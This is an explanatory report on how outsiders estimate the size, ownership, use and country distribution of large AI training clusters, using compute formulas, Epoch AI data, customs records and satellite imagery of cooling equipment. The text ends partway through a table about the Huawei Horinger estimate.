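# Verifying the cost and use of large AI computing clusters in different countries

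## What a large training cluster is and why its size is hard to learn

A training cluster is a large group of computer processors networked to work together on one job. Companies and governments use these clusters to produce artificial intelligence models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of processors, cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Companies are building such clusters in the United States, China, the Gulf states, Europe and Southeast Asia. They tend to publicize the projects but release few details. An owner may disclose a planned power figure or a target number of processors, but not what the site cost, how much of it is already running or what it is running. Outsiders have to work these things out from other evidence, and some are much harder to establish than others.

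### Chips, clusters and data centers

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) make their own. A single chip is far too slow to produce a leading model, so engineers connect thousands of them with fast network links to form a cluster.

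Clusters are housed in data centers, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public list of the largest sites, counts a group of neighbouring buildings as one AI data center if they contain AI chips and share an owner or operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and need not be networked together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses a narrower unit, a system on one contiguous campus that can support training large models. A data center's chip count can therefore overstate the size of its largest cluster.

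The chips do three kinds of work: training, inference and experiments. A model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the computer has the model predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and corrects the parameters after each batch of errors. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Developers also run experiments, most of which never become a product. An owner can move the same chips from one kind of work to another.

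### A quantity and a speed

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. A cluster's power is its speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because these speeds are so high, announcements often use EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. Training size relates to cluster power as distance does to speed, but the abbreviations are so alike that even specialists confuse them, and some papers write "flops" for the total.

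Time turns one into the other:

training computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the job achieves. It always falls short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because machines break down. Suppose that a company runs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), that each has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that utilisation is 35%, a figure assumed for the example. Then:

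100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

There is a second route to the same total, which starts from the model and ignores the hardware. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set it out in an appendix. To make its prediction for one token, the model puts each parameter through one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

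training computation (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues say is typically under 10% of the total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

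The first route uses the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation, while the second uses the size of the model and of its training data. If a developer publishes either set of figures, readers can work out the training computation.

### Why one cluster can have several speeds

A computer stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits, called its precision. A 64-bit number is far more exact than an 8-bit one. But a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller, and short numbers take less time to fetch from memory, so the same chip can do many more short operations per second. Physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the traditional supercomputer rankings use them, but AI models can work with lower precision. According to Pilz and colleagues, training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025, and partly on to 8-bit. Epoch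 AI's *Methodology* assumes that most leading training runs now use 8 bits.

For example, Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 chips and a speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 200 EFLOPS, at 16 bits. The same chips reach about 400 EFLOPS at 8 bits, but would reach only a small fraction of either figure at 64 bits. A figure in EFLOPS therefore means little unless the owner also states the precision, and a comparison between two countries' clusters can be badly wrong if one figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and the other is for 8-bit.

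Epoch AI compares sites that use different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents (H100e). It adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site and divides by the speed of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3.958 × 10^15, but only for calculations in which a fixed share of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Training rarely meets that condition, so Epoch AI halves the figure. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory and networking. Pilz and colleagues caution that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training.

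Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, and its NVL72 server holds 36 GB200s, or 72 B200s. When a company says it has bought 50,000 GB200s, it could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000 chips.

### Two kinds of power

Because chip counts are often missing, people describe clusters by their electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Power figures also come in two kinds. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system.

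Epoch AI has calculated how the power used by AI chips relates to the power used by the whole facility, for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers at peak load. The rest of the server raises the power needed by the chips alone by a factor of 1.53. Network switches and other computing equipment add a factor of 1.14, and cooling and losses add a factor of 1.4. Together these come to 2.44, so only about 41% of the facility's power reaches the AI chips. If a developer announces a "500 MW" site and means facility power, dividing by 1.4 gives an IT power of about 357 MW. News reports seldom specify whether a figure refers to facility power or IT power.

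A site's power capacity also differs from its consumption. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, but such sites typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Which cluster is largest depends on the unit used. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the customer, has the most IT power on the list, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100e).

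### How developers stopped publishing

For a few years, outsiders did not need to estimate training computation because developers published it. Brown and colleagues published a table of the parameters, tokens and total FLOP for every version of GPT-3 and for several rival models. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were similarly open, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could list the training computation of five families of models from different teams. The largest, Google's PaLM, had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

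OpenAI stopped publishing such details with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Citing competition and the safety implications of large models, the company gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation or dataset construction. Some graphs in the report show training computation on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4's training computation at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from what is known of the hardware and the length of the run, and marks the estimate as low-precision.

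| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | not published | not published | not published; Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same amount of computation to train, though Gopher has four times as many parameters. A leaked parameter count is therefore not enough to determine how much computation a model's training took unless the number of training tokens is also known.

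Other developers followed OpenAI in disclosing less about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameters, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. It adds that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training computation cannot be fully substantiated because the American developers have not reported theirs. The documentation that developers do publish is also more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes a move from one long research paper to a mixture of safety documents, launch posts and product pages.

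*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training computation was among the most opaque topics. The drop may not all reflect new secrecy, because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, and fewer companies submitted their own reports. The average in 2023 was also only 37. But the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which disclosed 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training computation in 2024, gave no such figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that have spent heavily on computing may regard it as a competitive advantage and prefer not to describe it. IBM, however, earned every available point on the inputs to its models, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

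### Who reports now

The remaining information comes from several sources. Companies still volunteer some facts in annual reports and executives' posts. Local permit offices in the United States publish applications for construction and backup diesel generators. Journalists find unannounced sites; Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. National governments publish some statistics and plans. Epoch AI combines much of this with satellite images to estimate what each site can do. Commercial analysts also sell databases.

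The public record has improved quickly but is still far from complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) initially covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. Epoch AI now estimates that the hub covers 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is itself an estimate.

### Four separate unknowns

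An outsider may want to know any of four things about a cluster, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A description of a cluster covers where it is, who owns the building, who owns the chips, and its size, cost and use. Size can be measured in chips, H100-equivalents or megawatts. Cost can mean the capital cost of building and equipping the site, or the amortised cost of one training run, which is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the energy. Use covers which company runs jobs on the chips, how many chips each job takes, and whether the job is training, inference or experiments. Pilz and colleagues note that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since customers abroad can rent chips through a cloud service. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave its users unknown, because the rental agreements are often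 secret.

It is easy to underestimate how much the use of a cluster can vary for a given size. Suppose an outsider has counted the 100,000 chips of the earlier example exactly. If the owner gave all of them to one 8-bit run for 90 days, the run used 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If half the chips served customers and the other half did a 16-bit run for 60 days, that run used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation, one sixth as much. Size does set an upper limit, which is sometimes enough to rule out a large run. A site with 1,000 H100e could perform only about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year even at 100% utilisation, so it could not reach 10^26.

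How much such uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for additional duties, so its regulators need to know how much computation went into a particular model, and the size of the developer's data centers is only indirect evidence of that. Forecasters face the same problem when they bet on whether a model has passed some amount of computation by a given date. To decide which sales of AI chips to license, export control officials need to know who owns a site and who rents it from abroad. Military planners assessing a rival state need to know its total capacity and how much of it the state could commandeer, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of two may be enough. Electricity planners can ignore the models, but they need to know a facility's power demand years before the chips arrive.

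## Which countries have the largest clusters, who owns them and who uses them from abroad

The five largest publicly documented AI data centers are in the United States. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. The largest known site outside the United States is in Malaysia, and the owner of its chips is unknown. A ranking of countries depends on what it means for a country to "have" a cluster and on whether planned sites count.

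### Announced, under construction and operational

Press coverage often describes a site at its planned size as though it already existed, even when it has only been announced or is still under construction. A site is operational once chips are running there. Many large sites are at more than one stage at once because owners open them building by building.

Announcements are the least reliable evidence, because plans change. OpenAI had planned to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW, but Epoch AI reports that it directed the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with the developer Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site. Anyone relying on OpenAI's original plan would have identified the right country but the wrong size and, for part of the land, the wrong user.

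Another site in OpenAI's Stargate building programme, in Shackelford County, Texas, was still under construction and had no working capacity when a satellite photographed it in April 2026. Epoch AI projects that it will have 2 GW and 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028, almost three times what Colossus 2 has now.

Even "operational" is usually an estimate, since outsiders rarely learn when an owner switches the chips on. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that a building there enters service about five months after its roof is complete. In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. This gave the estimates some support, because the number was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI had counted as open.

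The evidence for the Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, is weaker. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists it at 473 MW and 584,000 H100e, but the latest satellite image dates from March 2026. Four of the ten buildings looked unfinished in the spring, and Epoch AI allowed three months to complete them and three more to reach full capacity. About half of the listed power, 233 MW, is therefore a projection. The projected date has passed, but no later image confirms that the site has reached that capacity.

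### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A cluster can have ties to three countries: the one where the chips are located, the one where their owner is headquartered, and the one where their user is headquartered. The host government controls the land, electricity and building permits, and can send inspectors. The owner's government can regulate the company that decides who gets the chips. The user's country matters because the user ends up with a model.

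The big American sites usually have American owners and users, though these are often different companies. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses Oracle's at Abilene. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 2 and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), shares it with Anthropic, a direct competitor, and with Cursor, which makes programming software. Epoch AI notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they train and run them on.

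Even clusters in the United States can have foreign users. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, alongside Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner, a site in New York State. According to the same data, the British company Nscale owns the chips at Sines in Portugal, and the American company Microsoft uses them.

The owners and users of clusters are hardest to identify in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Singapore imports both water and power, and in 2019, when data centers were using 7% of its electricity, it imposed a moratorium on new ones. Operators moved to Johor, where land is cheap and energy is abundant (Fortune, 2025). DayOne, which is headquartered in Singapore, operates the buildings of the Nusajaya campus, but Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user.

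There is evidence that Chinese companies are active in Johor, but it does not show who is at Nusajaya. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Microsoft are both spending billions of dollars on facilities in the state. A Chinese company could generally rent chips there lawfully. Epoch AI explains that American export controls generally permit customers in China to use cloud computing outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

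Who rents Nusajaya would make a large difference to any comparison of the United States and China. Epoch AI's estimates for the two largest Chinese sites in the table below and for three others (at Wuhu, Zhangbei and a second campus in Ulanqab) add up to about 337,000 H100e. Nusajaya alone has an estimated 584,000. If a Chinese company rented all of it, that company would have more computing power in Malaysia than those five sites have combined. If Microsoft rented it, the site would add to the American lead. A count by location assigns all of it to Malaysia in either case.

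It is clearer who owns and uses Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, but there is no record yet of it operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Land clearing began in June 2025, and the latest image, from November 2025, shows two partly complete buildings. Epoch AI expects these buildings to open in December 2026 with 200 MW and 253,000 H100e, and the site to reach 1 GW and about 2 million H100e in January 2028. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* describes the 1 GW site as the first phase of a 5 GW campus.

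Chip supply could delay it. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the site. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5 H100e. At that rate, a full year's allowance would just fill the first 200 MW, and the remaining 1.77 million H100e would take seven more years of the same allowance. The 2028 date therefore seems to require far more powerful chips, a larger allowance, or both.

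*OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI signed a multiyear agreement with the Australian company Firmus for dedicated capacity at two planned data centers in Malaysia. Smaller foreign sites are already running. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) describes an Indonesian site where the American company Oracle owns the chips. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, includes a site in Norway that belongs to the American cloud company CoreWeave. The data list OpenAI as the Norwegian site's user but mark this as speculative.

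In China itself, a cluster's location is usually much easier to establish than its size, owner or users. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but lists no user. Satellite images of the cooling equipment are the main evidence for the site's size. At Ulanqab, in the same region, the data center company VNET runs a campus that it describes as oriented towards large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips, but labels both as speculative. Epoch AI listed VNET as the owner until 30 October 2026.

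### The largest sites in late 2026

| Site | Status | IT power (MW) | H100e | Chip owner | User | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | | |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Operational | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | Epoch AI, 30 Nov |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Operational | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Epoch AI, 30 Nov |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Operational | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 30 Nov |
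| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Operational | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta | Epoch AI, 30 Nov |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Operational | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Epoch AI, 30 Nov |
| **China** | | | | | | |
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Operational | 221 | 123,000 | ByteDance (speculative) | ByteDance (speculative) | Epoch AI, 30 Oct |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Operational | 170 | 81,000 | Huawei | Not named | Epoch AI, 6 Nov |
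| **Other countries** | | | | | | |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Operational (half by projection) | 473 | 584,000 | Unknown | Not named | Epoch AI, 2 Oct |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Operational | 72 | 84,000 | Oracle | Not named | Epoch AI, 15 Jul |
| CoreWeave Norway | Operational | 42 | 51,000 | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | Globaia, 4 Sep |
| Sines, Portugal | Operational | Not given | 32,000 | Nscale | Microsoft | Epoch AI, 11 Jun |
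| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Under construction | 0 (1,000 planned) | 0 (2,021,000 planned) | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 18 Nov |
| Two Firmus sites, Malaysia | Announced | Not given | Not given | Firmus | OpenAI | Gonzales, 8 Sep |

The American and Chinese sites differ much more in computing capacity than in power. Colossus 2 has about seven times the IT power of Horinger but 18 times the capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e). It has nearly 1,200 H100e per megawatt, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has fewer than 500.

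The type of chip is also one of the less certain facts about Chinese sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI credited Alibaba's site at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100e. By September, Globaia's copy of the data gave 32,000, assuming that the site holds Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing its view of which chips were inside (*AI data centers updates*). Its estimate of the site's power fell by only 2 MW.

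Because Epoch AI's list is incomplete, Saudi Arabia, India, France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan may have large clusters even though they do not appear in such a table. Announcements cannot fill this gap, because a planned capacity does not show that any chips are running. For instance, Converge Digest lists a planned initial capacity of 0.23 GW for a Stargate site near Narvik in Norway, more than five times the size of the CoreWeave site.

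### Country shares from a count of clusters

Pilz and colleagues estimated each country's share for the period up to early 2025 by finding as many clusters as possible and adding them up. They found candidates through automated Google searches and existing lists, then looked up each one's chips, speed, owner, location and opening date by hand. The most useful sources were company announcements, a database of notable AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers whose owners volunteer results.

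To qualify, a system had to contain chips suited to AI and reach at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time, a threshold that rose every year. The search produced 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 from earlier years. Pilz and colleagues calculated country shares from the 470 systems they were confident were real and working, and growth rates from the 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

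In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, up from about 70% at the start of 2019. China had about 15%, down from about 20%. China's share seemed to climb to 40% by the start of 2022 before it fell again, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that was a real trend or a result of thin data. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be leading supercomputing countries, played only marginal roles in March 2025.

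The totals were 850,000 H100e for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. The American total was 7.7 times the Chinese one in H100e (Pilz and colleagues write "almost 9 times", which is more than their rounded totals give). In 16-bit performance it was 4.8 times as large, at 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s against 1.9 × 10^20. The ratios probably differ because the H100e figure uses each chip's performance at the lowest precision it supports, and many of the Chinese systems had chips without a faster 8-bit mode.

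The study's main weakness is coverage. Pilz and colleagues compared their totals with chip production and sales, and estimated that they had found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so each country's true total was probably five to ten times higher. Their data included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. They warn that a single additional system could significantly change the distribution, but they still consider the country shares reliable because they could check them against other data.

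Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's figures to compare countries, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about its projects.

The study's clearest finding is that companies' share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the speed of xAI's original Colossus. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to the commercial success of AI models, which attracted investment that public science budgets could not match. Companies publish less than governments do, so the real shift may be larger than the data show, and most of the world's AI computing power now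 belongs to owners that are harder for outsiders to track.

From 2019 to 2025, the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, or doubled about every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power needs and hardware costs both roughly doubled every year. If these trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a single site could get so much power and expect developers to spread training runs over several locations. Outsiders estimating how large a training run could be would then have to measure several sites, possibly with different owners.

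### Country shares from customs records

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates based mainly on customs records instead of a search for clusters. Foundries in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so the chips in nearly every other country have crossed a border, where customs officials recorded them. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer uses these records to estimate where the chips went and adds production data for countries that make their own. By these estimates, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

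Customs records can include clusters that nobody has found, because the servers had to enter the country even if the owner keeps the data center's address secret. The records are less informative about the hardware because they sort goods into broad categories and report value rather than computing speed. An analyst therefore has to estimate what share of the servers contained AI chips and how powerful those chips were. The importing and exporting countries' records can also differ. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

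The results look close to Pilz and colleagues' 75% and 15%, but the two estimates need not agree because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues counted systems that were working in March 2025, including some from before 2019. The explorer counts chips that have arrived since 2022, whether or not anyone has installed them. Most of those chips are also newer than the earlier study. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 70% of the computing power sold by mid-2026 was sold after March 2025.

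The count of clusters and the customs estimate have very different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that both put the United States above 70% and China at 15% or less. They differ more on the rest of the world, which has about 10% in the count and 18% in the customs estimate. The building boom in places like Johor could explain the difference, but so could poor coverage of smaller countries in the earlier study.

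Both are estimates of where chips are. The American share would be even larger if chips were counted by owner, since five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and others. Neither customs records, which stop at the border, nor lists of owners can show how much of the capacity in the United States or Malaysia is used by customers in China, the Gulf or elsewhere.

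### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity grows faster because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. The seven-month rate was an estimate from June 2026 and has held since. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had almost 15 times as many 27 months later.

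At that pace, the top figure in a six-month-old list is a little over half the current record. Comparisons between countries become outdated just as quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2. By the end of the month, the capacity Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 had grown, and the same estimate for Horinger was 5.5% of it.

Individual places in the ranking are even less stable. Between October 2025 and May 2026 the record passed from Microsoft's site in Atlanta to New Carlisle, then to Meta Prometheus, back to New Carlisle and again to Prometheus. Some of the movement comes from revised estimates rather than construction. Epoch AI estimated Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in its June data, yet the site was missing from the top five in a November edition of the list. By the end of that month it was back, in fourth place by both measures. Forecasts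 slip too. Epoch AI's June data also included a forecast that Prometheus would reach a million H100e by October, which it did not.

Although the largest site has changed since 2024, every record holder has been American. The dates of past records also show roughly how far behind other countries are. Nusajaya's estimated capacity in October 2026 would have made it the world's largest site in early 2026. The 123,000 H100e at VNET's Ulanqab campus would have been a record in late 2024, so the largest Chinese site in the table is about two years behind. Outsiders probably miss more sites in China than in the United States, so two years is better treated as an upper limit on the gap.

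## How outsiders estimate a cluster's size

Most of the figures given so far for individual sites are estimates by Epoch AI, and most of those start from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The machines that remove this heat from a large site are bulky and usually outdoors, so a satellite can photograph them even though the chips are out of sight. An analyst can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computing equipment uses, then use that power figure to estimate the number of chips. An error at either step carries through to the final figure.

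### Finding a site and reading the images

Analysts usually start with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts that name a town or county. They then look through free images of the area for a large patch of cleared land or a familiar type of building. Once they knew that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised the site because its buildings looked like those of an Amazon data center in Indiana. Analysts also find some sites by accident. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park.

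Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top and stand beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, in a row of long boxes along the building's side.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States this is usually an open grey slab covered in equipment, but in China it is often indoors.

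A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free and frequent images, but each pixel covers ten metres of ground. Analysts can use these images to date when land was cleared or a roof was completed, but they need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Analysts therefore have few detailed images of any one site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists five such images for one of the largest data centers in the world.

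Permits add details that images lack. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists the number and power of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity gives a rough idea of the site's size. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, increasingly so at the largest sites.

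A permit also describes a plan, which may differ from what the owner has built. In March 2026, Mississippi's regulator permitted 41 permanent generators, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, at the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. By mid-May, the market-data firm Cleanview estimated from satellite images that the plant had 59 turbines totaling 1.3 GW, which is close to the permitted capacity, but none of them were the permanent units in the permit.

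Companies sometimes provide the best evidence themselves. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and chip count in an annual report, and SpaceX disclosed chip counts for Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The analysts count the units at a site, estimate the capacity of each, and calculate:

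IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat greater than the IT power. Facility power then follows from a second formula:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has evidence of a different value, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which build very efficient data centers, and 1.4 for others.

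The number of chips depends on the rated power of one chip and on the other equipment that each chip needs:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server and IT overhead factors given earlier for Nvidia's GB200 servers are 1.53 and 1.14, which multiply to about 1.74. The site's number of H100 equivalents is its chips' combined peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

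The first two buildings at Abilene have 206 MW of IT power. A B200 chip in a GB200 server has a rated power of about 1,200 W. Multiplying this by 1.74 gives 2,088 W per chip, so 206 MW can supply about 98,700 chips. Each chip has a peak 8-bit speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so together they equal about 249,000 H100e. The figure in Epoch AI's data is 254,674, about 2% higher.

When a company discloses its chip count, analysts can estimate power from the chips instead of chips from the power. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than starting from the cooling, but companies rarely disclose the count. Epoch AI also estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by a fixed cost per watt, so any error in the power estimate carries over to the cost.

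The formulas work only if the analyst knows which chips the cluster contains, and the owner usually has not said. In that case, Epoch AI relies on its separate estimates of which companies bought which chips, and assumes that chips enter service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of Google's TPU v6e and v7. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the purchase estimates, such as xAI's, are themselves derived from data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent estimates.

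Images occasionally help outsiders infer which chips a cluster uses. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene have the same design as the first two but slightly larger cooling units. Epoch AI inferred that they hold the same number of servers, with each server using slightly more power. This fits Nvidia's newer B300, sales of which were rising at the time.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

The estimate for Horinger, outside Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, relies heavily on assumptions because the owner says little. Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Only two later received enough cooling for AI chips, so Epoch AI counts just the buildings in those two.

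By February 2025 Building 1 was structurally complete, and Building 4 lacked only a few cooling towers. Neither was necessarily in use, because installing the servers in a finished building can take months. In a satellite image from 11 June 2025, some of the fans on Building 1 had coloured smears. A satellite's sensor typically records red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart, so a moving object appears in a slightly different place in each colour. The smears meant that the fans were turning, and Epoch AI listed the building as operational, with 42 MW and 19,000 H100 equivalents.

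An image from March 2026 showed water vapour above Building 1. Cooling towers evaporate water, which condenses into a visible cloud in cold air. Building 4 had no cloud above it and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front of it, which raised the estimated total to 87 MW and 41,000 H100e. By 18 August, fans were also turning on Building 5, and the estimated total reached 170 MW and 81,000 H100e.

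Building 2 was structurally complete in June but does not count towards that total. The local government announced in September that the builders had filed for its completion. Epoch AI allowed three more months for servers and estimated that the building would open on 22 December, bringing the site to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e.

| Input | Observed or assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finished buildings | Observed | Satellite images up to August 2026 |
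| Type and number of cooling units | Observed | High-resolution images |
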